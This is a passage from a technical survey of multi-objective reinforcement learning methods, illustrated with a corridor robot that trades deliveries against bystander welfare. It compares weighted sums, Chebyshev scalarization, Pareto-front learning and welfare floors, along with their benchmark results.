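| Conditioned, trained at the current weight only | 0.316 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Conditioned, trained at random past weights only | 0.218 | 0.102 | 0.149 |
| Conditioned, trained at both | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 |

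When the weight jumped, a conditioned network trained only at the current weight did worse than a network without a weight input, because it lost its earlier policies. The diverse buffer cut the full method's regret by almost two thirds. Separate networks did as well as the single network when the weight rarely changed, but when the weight drifted, none of them had time to converge.

Envelope Q-learning, the method of Yang and colleagues, changes the target. Suppose the network is learning for w = 0.3, and its estimates inside the corridor at that weight are (10, 0) for full speed and a poor (6, 4) for giving way. These score 7 and 5.4, so the simple target uses full speed. From its practice at w = 0.6, the network may already have the correct estimate for giving way, (8, 6), which at w = 0.3 scores 7.4. The simple target can't use it, because it looks only at predictions for w = 0.3. The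 envelope target is

y = r + γ × the vector Q(s′, a′, w′) with the highest score at w, over all actions a′ and all weights w′.

In practice the search covers only the weights in the current batch. Yang and colleagues proved that, with exact values, each round of this update multiplies the largest error in the weighted scores by at most γ, so the scores converge to the best possible at every weight. The proof does not extend to neural networks, for which they had to adjust the training. The network first learns to match the target vectors, then training gradually shifts its emphasis to matching their weighted scores.

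They compared the envelope target with the simple one in four environments, with five training runs each. One environment was a binary tree with 64 fruits at its tips. Each fruit had a different mix of six nutrients and was the best choice at some weighting. Coverage, measured from 0 to 1, combined the share of the best fruits that the agent found with the share of the fruits it found that were among the best. The envelope method scored 0.987 and the simple target 0.914. Both scored lower with 128 fruits. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, the envelope method averaged 321 over random weights and the simple target averaged 163, but the standard deviation across runs was nearly half of each average.

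The third variant keeps a set of policies and combines them each time it chooses an action. It uses successor features, which come from research on agents that must solve many tasks whose rewards are weighted sums of the same quantities. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of those quantities after each action, so here they are the policy's value vectors. Generalized policy improvement scores each action at w under every known policy and takes the action with the highest score.

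Suppose the robot will meet three people in the corridor and has learned only Rush. Giving way to one person loses two thirds of a unit of task reward and gains 2 units of welfare. At w = 0.5, rushing past everyone scores 5, while giving way to the first person and then rushing scores 5.67, so the robot gives way. It gives way to the second and third people for the same reason, so it ends up following Yield, which it never trained on, and scores 7. However, this method can miss a plan whose first step pays off only if an unfamiliar second step follows.

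*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) closes such gaps by adding policies at corner weights until they form a convex coverage set, after which the combination is optimal at every weight. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) chooses the next training weight by the improvement predicted from generalized policy improvement. Its GPI-PD version also learns a model of the environment and uses the predicted improvement to choose which experience to replay.

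### Hypervolume and expected utility

Most comparisons of these methods use two measures. One is expected utility, the agent's average weighted score over randomly drawn weights when it follows the policy it produces for each weight. A corridor robot that always follows the best policy for the given weight has an expected utility of 7.92 when tested at weights spread evenly from 0 to 1. A robot that always follows Yield gets 7.

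Hypervolume measures the set of value vectors the agent can produce, without using the weights. It is the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) of all outcomes that some policy in the set matches or beats on every objective, measured from a reference point that the experimenter picks. From the reference point (0, 0), Yield covers 8 × 6 = 48. Rush and Stay out add nothing, because each scores 0 on one objective. From (−5, −5), Yield alone covers 143 and the three policies together cover 173. The reference point can therefore determine whether the extreme policies add to the hypervolume. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) warn of this in general terms in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

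Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weight produces which policy. A robot that rushed at w = 0.9 and stayed out at w = 0.1 would have the same hypervolume as a perfect one. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an ordering score. This is the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the result on that objective, rescaled from 0 to 1. It is 1 if raising a weight always raises the corresponding result. The paper also reports the share of the agent's solutions that aren't dominated by any of its other solutions.

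### What has overtaken the early methods

The usual test bed is MO-Gymnasium, a library that includes small games, Minecart and simulated walking robots, which often trade speed against energy use. *MO-Playground* (2026), a rival toolkit, calls MO-Gymnasium's tasks unrealistic and notes that the library doesn't run on graphics processors, which limits how much training researchers can do.

Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim on MO-Gymnasium in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They report that their method, MORL-FB, outperforms envelope Q-learning, GPI-PD and several other methods across the library's tasks, by a wide margin when training uses only a few different weights. The method adapts reward-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent prepares for any reward function. One network, B, turns each state and action into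 a list of numbers. For a given weight, the agent multiplies B's output for each stored step by that step's weighted reward and averages the results to get a vector z. A second network, F, takes the state, the action and z, and the dot product of its output with z estimates the weighted score. Changing the weight therefore only requires recomputing the average.

The plain reward-free algorithm did badly because much of its exploration was of situations that don't matter under any weighting of the objectives. Chen and colleagues instead sample weights during training and compute z from small random batches of stored steps. Because the batches differ, the agent also practises on many slightly different reward functions. In principle, the same method could handle a definition of bystander welfare written after training, but the agent would have practised mostly on the old one.

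These are the developers' own results, and the field has not settled on a winner. In September 2026, Bonin and colleagues still built their study around GPI-PD and CAPQL, both from 2023. Jiang and colleagues compared four methods, with five training runs each, on 16 problems in which a simulated city planner divides resources among competing needs. The method from *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had the highest hypervolume on most of them, ahead of envelope Q-learning. But on three problems with five objectives, only 16%, 9% and 22% of its solutions were not dominated by another of its own solutions, so somebody who sets the weight once would usually get a dominated solution there. Jiang and colleagues' own baseline, built on the standard algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), had the largest share of non-dominated solutions and held up best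 on the hardest problems. It combines the objectives by smooth Tchebycheff scalarization instead of a weighted sum.

PPO learns only from fresh runs, so it can't reuse an old step under many weights, but its training tends to be more stable. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) gives PPO the weight as an input and reports that it compared well with envelope Q-learning in three environments. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network, to turn the weight into a complete policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, the hypernetwork did best overall and had the fewest parameters of the three methods compared, one of which stored more than 1,000 separate policies for a single task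 with three objectives. However, it used 12 million to 120 million steps of experience per task, while the method that reused old steps needed only 10 million but took more computing time.

### Weights that training neglects

How well a network performs at a given weight depends on its training at that weight. Terekhov and Gulcehre drew weights uniformly, and some of their policies still went wrong at the edges of the range, where one objective (fuel, in their case) drops out of the sum. For the corridor robot, the edges are w = 0, where it ignores people, and w = 1, where it has no reason to deliver anything.

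Some methods that try to save data make the gaps worse. In hindsight relabelling, the agent stores each step with the trade-off it achieved instead of the weight it was given. If the robot was supposed to be careful but mostly made deliveries, it treats the run as a good example of how to act when deliveries matter most. Bonin and colleagues tested relabelling on 36 combinations of an algorithm and an MO-Gymnasium environment. It worsened results in 19 of them, by up to four standard deviations, and improved results in one.

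The cause was that the training data covered too little of the range of weights. A simulated hopping robot that falls over after a few steps has achieved some narrow trade-off by accident. If this happens often, most of the training data are labelled with that trade-off, and the network learns little about other weights. Bonin and colleagues measured the share of weights at which the agent scored less than 90% of what it would have scored without relabelling. The share was 69% with relabelling and 6% after a simple repair, in which the new label is three quarters the original weight and one quarter the achieved one. The repair brought 16 of the 19 damaged combinations back to normal.

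The usual relabelling formula sets negative totals to zero before it computes the achieved weight. If the designer scores bystander welfare as a penalty, which is never positive, the achieved bystander weight is always 0. A run at w = 0.8 is then stored as an example of w = 0, however careful the robot was. With the one-quarter mixture alone, the label would be 0.6, which is still too low. Rescaling each objective to its own range before computing the weight removed most of the damage in environments with a cost objective. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the new weights at random.

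### Blurred policies and averaged values

The best policy changes abruptly at a breakpoint, while a neural network's output tends to change smoothly with w. At w = 0.65 the corridor robot should enter, because Yield scores 6.7 and Stay out scores 6.5. An error of 0.2 in the network's estimates is enough to reverse the choice. The robot then loses only 0.2 in score, but it makes no deliveries when it should make 8. Jiang and colleagues saw this kind of difficulty on problems with sudden jumps in reward, where solutions were worse and varied more between training runs than on a smooth problem with the same structure.

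Competing objectives can also interfere with each other inside the network. Terekhov and Gulcehre point out that updates that favour one reward may cancel updates that favour another in the parameters they share. Their designs give each objective its own first layer, or generate the last layer from the weight. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead combines the updates to limit the conflict. On six robot tasks from MO-Gymnasium, this gave the highest hypervolume in three and the smallest gaps between neighbouring solutions in five.

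A policy can cover a wider range of trade-offs but follow the weight less reliably. On a planning problem with 100 resources and 100 needs, Jiang and colleagues replaced a plain network with one designed for graphs. Hypervolume, which measures coverage, rose from 3.6 million to 14.2 million, but the ordering score, which measures how reliably the policy follows the weight, fell from 0.86 to 0.67. With two objectives and a weighted sum, raising the weight w on bystander welfare never lowers that welfare if the agent is exactly optimal. If raising w lowers bystander welfare for a weight-conditioned robot, the robot has a training error. Testers can check for this before deployment by sweeping w from 0 to 1 and recording the results.

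A designer can also cover the range of weights with several policies instead of one. Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu (2023), in *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, divide the weights into regions and keep one robust policy for each as a starting point for further learning when the weight or the environment changes. Their method performed clearly better than two older methods when the environment kept changing, and about as well when it didn't.

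Averaging causes a different problem, value-function interference. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three objectives, in which the utility is twice the first number minus the product of the other two. One action leads at random to (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), and both outcomes have a utility of 9. Another always gives (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. The learner stores only the average of the first action's outcomes, (7, −3, −3), whose utility is 5, so it prefers the worse action. Across many settings, with 100 repetitions each, all but one of the learners with a learning rate of 0.7 or less made this mistake. The same mistake can happen in a deterministic environment if the agent breaks ties at random.

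With a weighted sum, averaging the value vectors of tied options does not affect the choice of action. At w = 0.25, where Rush and Yield tie, their average (9, 3) has the same score as either. But the network may then output (9, 3) for a robot that does one or the other, which would mislead a person who chooses by looking at value vectors. Averaging can also change the choice of action if the utility function is not a weighted sum, for example when it sets a minimum level of welfare.

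### When harm is rare

Harm to bystanders is often rare, and this affects high values of w most. Suppose the designer records bystander welfare only as −100 for a collision, and that Rush, which drives at full speed, collides once in 1,000 runs. Rush is then worth (10, −0.1), and Yield, which never collides, is worth (8, 0). The robot should switch from Rush to Yield at about w = 0.95.

The robot has a 37% chance of seeing no collision in its first 1,000 full-speed runs. Until it sees one, every stored step has a welfare of 0, so the network prefers Rush at every weight below 1. At w = 1 all actions score 0, and its behaviour is arbitrary. If a collision comes within the first 100 runs, the robot may estimate the harm at 1 unit per run instead of 0.1, and the weight at which it stops rushing falls to 0.67. The same weight can therefore produce a reckless robot or a timid one, depending on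 luck in training. Standard measures barely reflect this difference, because a robot that rushes at every weight scores at most 0.1 below the best, and expected utility averages that shortfall over the whole range of weights.

The same pattern appears in experiments with other kinds of rare rewards. In one of Jiang and colleagues' planning problems, one objective gives no reward until the agent has produced more than 5 units. The agent often produced a few units and stopped, which used up resources and earned no reward. When one objective was much sparser than another, the agent failed to reach the sparse objective's best values even when the weights favoured that objective.

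The Mario game comes closest to rare harm, since one of its objectives is a large penalty each time Mario dies. After training, Yang and colleagues gave their agent a single hidden objective and let it search for the weights that scored highest on that objective. The search put 0.70 of the weight on coins when coins were the hidden objective, but only 0.35 on deaths when deaths were. The network may have learned the death penalty badly, or many different weightings may keep Mario alive equally well.

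The best-tested remedy is a diverse replay buffer, which keeps unusual runs. It helped a great deal in Minecart, where the ore reward is also rare and delayed. A collision gives a run an unusual return vector, so the buffer would tend to keep that run. Keeping such runs matters more for harm than for ore. An agent that learns to dig produces new examples of digging, but an agent that learns to avoid collisions stops producing examples of them, and an ordinary buffer soon has none left.

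Terekhov and Gulcehre used PopArt, which tracks the average and spread of each objective's totals and normalizes them so that an objective with large numbers doesn't dominate training. Normalizing can't make up for collisions that the agent never saw. If w multiplies the normalized scores, the exchange rate that w stands for also depends on what happened in training. MORL-FB has trouble with rare harm too. At w = 1, its vector z is an average of welfare rewards, which is zero for any batch without a collision, so z contains no information about which actions are safer.

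A designer can also replace the rare event with a signal that arrives on every run, such as the robot's speed near people or the distance at which it stops. Alamdari and colleagues used such a signal in their reward, which scores the state the agent leaves for others at the end of each run, whether or not anybody suffers from it. The network then has something to learn from at every weight. But the designer has to estimate how much each near miss contributes to actual harm, and a mistake in that estimate shifts every weight at which the agent's behavior changes.

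## Trade-offs that no weighted sum selects

Even with perfect training, a weight-conditioned corridor robot would never follow Wait, which earns 4 on the task and 7.5 on bystander welfare. Wait is on the Pareto front, but it is not best at any value of w. Such trade-offs are called unsupported.

### A dent in the Pareto front

At weight w, Wait scores 4 + 3.5w. That is higher than Yield's 8 − 2w only when w is above 0.73, and higher than Stay out's 10w only when w is below 0.62, so Wait never beats both. It comes closest at w = 2/3, where it scores 6.33 and the other two each score 6.67.

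The reason is easier to see on a graph with the task score on the horizontal axis and bystander welfare on the vertical. For a given w, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and a higher sum means a line further out. The best policy is the last one the line touches as it moves outward. The straight line between Yield at (8, 6) and Stay out at (0, 10) passes through (4, 8), half a unit above Wait. Wait is therefore in a concave region of the Pareto front, and it is never the last policy the line touches, whatever the value of w.

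Comparing exchange rates gives the same result. Going from Yield to Wait gives up 4 units of the task for 1.5 of welfare, or 2.67 per unit of welfare. Going from Wait to Stay out gives up another 4 for 2.5, or 1.6 per unit. A weighted sum applies a single exchange rate throughout, so if it favors Wait over Yield, it must also favor Stay out over Wait. Wait suits people whose exchange rate changes, for example because they care much more about the first 7 units of welfare than about the rest.

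Some trade-offs on the Pareto front are never selected by a weighted sum, whatever the weights. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) traces this limitation to a 1997 paper by Indraneel Das and John Dennis on the drawbacks of weighted sums in optimization. Peter Vamplew and three co-authors raised it for reinforcement learning in 2008, in *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts*. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) credits the 2008 paper with Deep Sea Treasure, a small game that has become the usual test for the problem. The player steers a submarine to one of ten treasures and loses a point for each step. The nearest treasure is worth 1 and is one step away, and the farthest is worth 124 and is 19 steps away. All ten are on the Pareto front, but a weighted sum only ever selects these two. For example, the treasure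 worth 24 is 13 steps away. Choosing it over the nearest one adds 12 steps for 23 units of treasure, about half a step per unit. Choosing the farthest instead adds 6 more steps for 100 more units, or 0.06 steps per unit, so any weights that favor 24 over the nearest treasure also favor the farthest over 24.

### What randomizing makes possible

If the robot may randomize and only averages count, Wait is unnecessary. An even mixture of Yield and Stay out averages (4, 8), which beats Wait's (4, 7.5). A robot that follows Yield on five runs out of eight and Stay out on the other three matches Wait's welfare of 7.5 and averages 5 on the task instead of 4.

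Randomizing removes every dent in this way, because the averages that randomized policies can achieve form the convex shape described earlier. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, credit Haoye Lu, Daniel Herman and Yaoliang Yu with proving the convexity and its main consequence, that weighted sums can then find every Pareto-optimal policy. Their own, more exact result is that if policies may be random, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it is best for some weighting that gives every objective a positive weight. If policies must be deterministic, a policy that is best for such a weighting is still Pareto optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies are not best for any such weighting.

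Losing the unsupported trade-offs therefore matters only for deterministic policies. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) note in *Divide and Conquer* that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability, for example in medical treatment protocols. Whether it is acceptable to randomize how much harm other people suffer is a separate question.

An agent can sometimes use memory instead of randomness to balance objectives. In an example from Röpke and colleagues, an agent in a single state can either collect a package, for a reward of (3, 0), or deliver one, for (0, 3). A deterministic policy without memory must always take the same action, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it earns (30, 0) or (0, 30). An agent that remembers its last action can alternate and earn about (15.8, 14.2). Similarly, a corridor robot that makes many trips in one run could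 yield on some and stay out on others, on a fixed schedule.

### A weight that leaves the outcome open

Randomizing between policies can achieve every Pareto-optimal average, but it doesn't let the operator choose among them with w. Suppose the robot follows Yield with probability p and otherwise stays out. It averages 8p on the task and 10 − 4p on welfare, and at w = 2/3 the weighted sum is 6.67 whatever p is. An operator who wants (4, 8) can set w to 2/3, the only weight at which that mixture is optimal, but a learning algorithm may return any mixture from (8, 6) to (0, 10), since all of them are optimal at that weight.

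An operator who tries many weights is unlikely to hit exactly 2/3 and would gain little by doing so. Qiu and colleagues point out that finding every trade-off on such an edge requires finding all the solutions of a single optimization problem, which is computationally hard.

In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) solved a problem with four states, two actions and two objectives at 100 different weightings, and the weighted sum gave only the corners of the Pareto front. They also tried CAPQL, Lu, Herman and Yu's method, which adds a bonus for random behaviour to the weighted sum. The bonus breaks ties and produces outcomes between the corners, but it also changes what the agent optimizes. A larger bonus can pull the agent further from the front, and CAPQL covered some parts of the front better than others.

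### Chebyshev scalarization

Another solution is to replace the sum. Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point, which combines the best score attainable on each objective separately. For the corridor robot this is (10, 10), which no policy reaches. The score is the larger of the two weighted shortfalls,

score = max[ (1 − w) × (10 − task), w × (10 − bystander welfare) ],

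and lower is better. At w = 0.7 the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Weighted task shortfall | Weighted welfare shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 | 1.8 |
| Yield | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Stay out | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.7 × 0 = 0 | 3.0 |
| Rush | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 | 7.0 |

Under the Chebyshev rule, Wait is best at weights between 0.6 and 0.8. Rush is best below about 0.17, Yield from there to 0.6, and Stay out above 0.8, so each of the four Pareto-optimal policies now has its own range. Qiu and colleagues proved, for both deterministic and randomized policies, that every Pareto-optimal policy is best under this rule for some set of positive weights.

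Under the Chebyshev rule, w sets the target ratio between the robot's task and welfare shortfalls, rather than an exchange rate between the two scores. At w = 0.7, the target task shortfall is 7/3 times the welfare shortfall. If the robot may mix policies, it can meet that ratio exactly by following Yield on 58% of runs and Stay out on the rest, which averages about (4.6, 7.7). At w = 0.75 it uses the even mixture, which averages (4, 8). Moving w from 0.66 to 0.67 lowers its average task score only from 5.07 to 4.96, whereas the same change makes a weighted-sum robot stop delivering entirely.

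One weakness of the rule is that only the larger shortfall counts, so the robot can do worse on the other objective without changing its score. At w = 0.5, Yield scores 2 because of its welfare shortfall. A slower version of Yield that earns (6, 6) also scores 2, so the robot may pick it and lose 2 units of task reward without improving welfare. The usual fix, augmented Chebyshev scalarization, adds a small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls, which breaks such ties in favour of the better policy.

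The other weakness is that the choice between two policies can depend on a third. Suppose an urgent parcel again raises the task score of Rush to 15, which moves the ideal point to (15, 10). At w = 0.7, Wait's score rises to 3.3, above Yield's unchanged 2.8, so the robot switches from Wait to Yield. Bystander welfare falls from 7.5 to 6, even though the robot doesn't follow Rush before or after the change. The fall is smaller than under a weighted sum at w = 0.5, but people in the corridor would find it just as hard to predict.

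### Solving for a mixture

A maximum has kinks, which makes it awkward to optimize directly. Qiu and colleagues instead use an algorithm that keeps a set of working weights, repeatedly shifts weight towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall, and improves the policy for the new weights. In a variant, the agent explores once, without any preference, and afterwards computes a policy for each preference from the same data. The number of exploratory runs it needs to get within ε of the best score grows with 1/ε². Unlike the methods of Wu and colleagues, the variant also estimates the rewards from the data. The algorithms only work for randomized policies, and Qiu and colleagues leave deterministic ones as an open question.

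Kubo and colleagues instead smooth the maximum. They replace it with

τ × log[ e^(weighted task shortfall / τ) + e^(weighted welfare shortfall / τ) ],

which approaches the ordinary maximum as τ shrinks towards zero. Their algorithm, Concave Mirror Descent Policy Iteration, repeats three steps.

1. Compute the current policy's average totals.
2. Turn them into working weights. Each objective gets its own weight multiplied by e^(weighted shortfall / τ), so an objective that is far behind gets much more weight.
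3. Improve the policy for the weighted sum with these working weights, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.

With w = 0.7 and τ = 1, the corridor robot's working weight on welfare is 0.95 while it follows Yield, which pushes it towards staying out. If it always stayed out, the working weight would drop to 0.10 and push it back. The penalty for large changes keeps it from jumping between yielding and always staying out. It settles on yielding in about 55% of runs, where it averages (4.4, 7.8) and the working weight is exactly 2/3. The robot is still optimizing a weighted sum, but at this weight yielding and staying out tie, so the shortfalls determine which mixture of the two it uses.

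For problems with finitely many states and actions, Kubo and colleagues proved that each weighting has one best value vector, that this vector moves continuously with the weights as long as no weight gets too close to zero, and that the error in the score shrinks at least in proportion to 1/k after k rounds. These proofs don't apply to neural networks, where the evidence for the method comes from tests. Across eight MO-Gymnasium tasks with discrete actions, its average rank among six methods was 1.75 on hypervolume, compared with 4.25 for the weighted-sum baseline. On expected utility the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Ranks also don't show how large the differences were. For robots with continuous actions, the full update was hard to make stable, and the researchers tested only a simplified version.

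### Why the ordinary recursion breaks

Both algorithms optimize a weighted sum in every round, so standard reinforcement learning methods still work. But no weighted sum selects a deterministic policy that lies in a dent in the Pareto front, so these methods can't find it.

Value iteration and Q-learning both use the Bellman recursion, which counts only future rewards. With a single reward or a weighted sum, the agent can ignore past rewards because they add the same amount to every option. Under the Chebyshev rule, past rewards can change which option is best. Suppose a run has two halves, the ideal point is (10, 10) and both objectives have equal weight, so the robot tries to minimize the larger of its two shortfalls. In the second half it can drive fast, for (4, 1), or carefully, for (1, 4), and the better choice depends on what it earned in the first half.

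- If the first half earned (6, 2), driving fast ends at (10, 3), with a largest shortfall of 7, and driving carefully ends at (7, 6), with a largest shortfall of 4. The robot should be careful.
- If the first half earned (2, 6), driving fast ends at (6, 7) and driving carefully at (3, 10). The robot should drive fast.

The robot is in the same place with the same options in both cases, but the right action depends on its accumulated reward, so an agent that stores one best action per state can't get both right. Including the accumulated reward in the state fixes this but makes the problem larger, because each place becomes a separate state for every accumulated reward the robot could have there.

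When outcomes depend on chance and the rule applies to average totals, the agent should combine its predictions with its accumulated reward averaged over all runs, which it usually can't compute. Röpke and colleagues use the current run's accumulated reward instead and acknowledge that this doesn't quite match the objective.

### Learning the front itself

Pareto Q-learning, which Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé published in 2014, does not require the operator to choose a rule during training. It works much like convex hull value iteration but discards only vectors that another vector dominates, so it would keep (4, 7.5) at the entrance to the corridor. The resulting policies form a Pareto coverage set, from which the operator can pick any trade-off on the front.

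Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared it with Q-learning under a weighted sum and under the Chebyshev rule. In Deep Sea Treasure, they trained the weighted-sum and Chebyshev versions separately at each of 11 weightings, spaced 0.1 apart, and averaged all results over ten trials.

| Method | Treasures found, out of 10 | Hypervolume (true front: 801.84) | Average distance from the true front |
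|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 | 4.12 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 | 3.61 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 0.14 |

Pareto Q-learning settled after about 60,000 steps, and the other two after about 150,000. The weighted sum found only the nearest and farthest of the ten treasures, as the geometry predicts. It still reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume, because the farthest treasure alone covers most of the area. On a front with a dent, a method can therefore reach a high hypervolume and still give the operator almost no choice.

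Chebyshev's poor result reflects the learning method more than the rule. Shah and Jeewa applied the rule at each step to the predicted future totals, leaving out the reward already accumulated, and this version of Q-learning is not guaranteed to find a Pareto-optimal policy. They saw both rules find treasures during training and lose them again, and suspected a bias towards some regions. Eleven weightings may also be too few to include one from every treasure's range.

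The second environment, Four-Room, has three objectives, one for each kind of object to collect, and nobody knows its true front. The weighted sum did better here, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49 and more solutions (12 against 9 in the results table, 14 against 11 in the text) from 64 weightings. Pareto Q-learning couldn't run because it stores a set of vectors for every combination of state and action, and Four-Room has too many combinations.

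Pareto Conditioned Networks, by Reymond and colleagues, replaces the table with a neural network, and the operator specifies a desired result instead of a weight. The network takes the state, the totals the agent should still earn and the number of steps it should take, and outputs an action.

After each run, the algorithm labels every step with the totals earned over the rest of the run and the number of steps left. It then trains the network to repeat the recorded action given that state and those totals. To improve, the agent picks one of the best results so far, raises the target on one objective by a random amount and tries to reach it. During a run it subtracts each reward from the target, so it doesn't need to track its accumulated reward separately. An operator could ask the corridor robot for (4, 7.5) and get Wait.

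In its best run, the network found all ten treasures in Deep Sea Treasure, while a baseline that trains a separate policy for each weighting found only the two extremes. Reymond and colleagues also tested the method on a synthetic problem with up to nine objectives. A competing method based on evolution strategies did as well or better on the worst-covered point with up to four objectives, but clearly worse with five or more.

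The method suits deterministic environments, which is a serious restriction when bystanders' welfare is at stake. Suppose the corridor is sometimes empty by chance. A robot that rushes through it then scores 10 on the task and harms nobody, so the algorithm stores full speed as the way to score high on both objectives. An operator who later asks for many deliveries and no harm would get a robot that rushes even when people are in the corridor.

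Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), from Röpke and colleagues, searches the Pareto front by setting a minimum for each objective instead of a weight. It needs a solver that takes these minimums, called a reference point, and either returns a Pareto-optimal policy that exceeds all of them or establishes that no such policy exists.

1. Optimize each objective separately, which gives Rush and Stay out.
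2. Ask for a policy that beats (0, 0). The solver returns Yield.
3. Ask for one that beats (8, 0), to search between Rush and Yield. There is none.
4. Ask for one that beats (0, 6), to search between Yield and Stay out. The solver returns Wait.
5. Ask for one that beats (4, 6) and then for one that beats (0, 7.5). There are none, and the search is complete.

Each answer rules out part of the remaining area, so the algorithm has an upper bound on how far any undiscovered trade-off can be from the ones it has found. If the scores range over 10 units and the tolerance is 1, it needs at most 19 queries for two objectives and at most 3,439 for four.

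The guarantees depend on an exact solver, but finding a deterministic policy with memory that beats a given reference point is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Röpke and colleagues instead trained neural networks using augmented Chebyshev scalarization, with the accumulated reward as an extra input, and corrected the search when a later result contradicted an earlier one. They measured the largest gap between any point on the best known front and the nearest solution found.

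| Environment | IPRO, best and worst of three versions | Pareto Conditioned Networks | GPI-LS | Envelope Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 5.2 | 28.6 |
| Minecart | 0.54 to 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MO-Reacher, a simulated arm with four targets | 2.84 to 15.02 | 18.95 | 8.5 | 11.41 |

GPI-LS and envelope Q-learning, which both rely on weighted sums, were slightly ahead in Minecart, which was built to have a convex front. A designer who knows that the front is convex therefore loses nothing by using them. IPRO was competitive everywhere but usually needed more training because it learns one policy at a time.

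### A welfare floor set at run time

The person in charge of the corridor may prefer to set a floor on bystander welfare and let the robot deliver as much as it can above it. Any floor above 0 and up to 6 selects Yield, one above 6 and up to 7.5 selects Wait, and one above 7.5 and up to 10 selects Stay out. The floor is in the same units as welfare, so nobody has to guess which weight will produce the level they want. It also holds when other options change. For example, if the urgent parcel raises the task score of Rush to 15, a floor of 7 still selects Wait. But a small change in the floor can still change the choice abruptly, as when raising it from 7.5 to 7.6 ends all deliveries.

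Dornheim trained a single network that takes the floor as an input, just as a weight-conditioned policy takes w. The network predicts each action's future total on both objectives. The agent considers only the actions whose predicted total on the protected objective is above the floor, and picks the one with the highest predicted total on the other objective. If no action is predicted to exceed the floor, it picks the one that comes closest. Training uses the same selection rule, because training as if the agent will later maximize each objective separately makes the predictions far too high.

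In Deep Sea Treasure, the floor applied to the value of the treasure and the agent minimized its steps. Over ten training runs, the floor-conditioned network found 98% of the ten treasures on average, while a network conditioned on the weights of a weighted sum found 20%. The floor-conditioned network first found the full front after about 61,000 training steps. Separate networks for ten different floors, which Dornheim chose using knowledge of the true front, took about 142,000. In a simulated metal-forming process with two quality measures, the floor-conditioned network covered the whole range of trade-offs, while the weighted-sum network found only solutions near the two ends.

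Neither test involved harm, and the method requires that runs end and that the reward with the floor be zero until the last step. The network predicts only future reward, so if the robot has already frightened somebody halfway down the corridor, comparing the prediction with the original floor gives the wrong answer. The reward that Alamdari and colleagues used would meet the requirement because it scores other people's prospects only in the final state. With a welfare score that changes at every encounter, the agent would also have to keep a running total and adjust the floor as it went.

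Maximizing one total while keeping another above a floor is called a constrained Markov decision process. Röpke and colleagues note that if the environment is known and finite and the policy may be random, the problem can be solved exactly in time that grows only polynomially with its size. For deterministic policies without memory, the problem is NP-complete, although standard optimization software often solves it in practice. For the corridor robot with a floor of 7, the best random policy yields on three runs out of four and stays out on the fourth. It averages 6 on the task and exactly 7 on bystander welfare, but bystander welfare is 6 on the runs when the robot enters the corridor.

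## Harm on average and harm in a single run

A robot that keeps bystander welfare at an average of 7 by yielding on three runs out of four breaks the floor on each of those three. This matters if the floor should hold for every run separately, but not if it should hold only for the average of many runs. Researchers have a formula for each requirement, and the two formulas can lead to different policies.

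### Two criteria

Let u be the utility function and E the average over all the runs that a policy can produce. The first criterion, scalarised expected returns (SER), averages the totals and then applies the utility function:

u( E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] )

The second, expected scalarised returns (ESR), applies the utility function to the totals of each run and then averages the results:

E[ u( r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ) ]

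With a weighted sum, scoring each run and then averaging gives the same result as averaging the outcomes and then scoring. At w = 0.5, Yield scores 7 and Stay out scores 5, so an even mixture of them scores 6 on average, and its average outcome of (4, 8) also scores 6. No bystander weight can therefore represent a preference for steady welfare over welfare that swings from run to run with the same average.

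A floor can. Suppose the utility is the task score, minus 20 if bystander welfare is below 7.

| Policy | Average outcome | Runs below the floor | Utility of the average (SER) | Average utility (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | (4, 7.5) | None | 4 | 4 |
| Even mixture of Yield and Stay out | (4, 8) | Half | 4 | −6 |
| Yield on three runs out of four, otherwise Stay out | (6, 7) | Three quarters | 6 | −9 |
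| Yield | (8, 6) | All | −12 | −12 |

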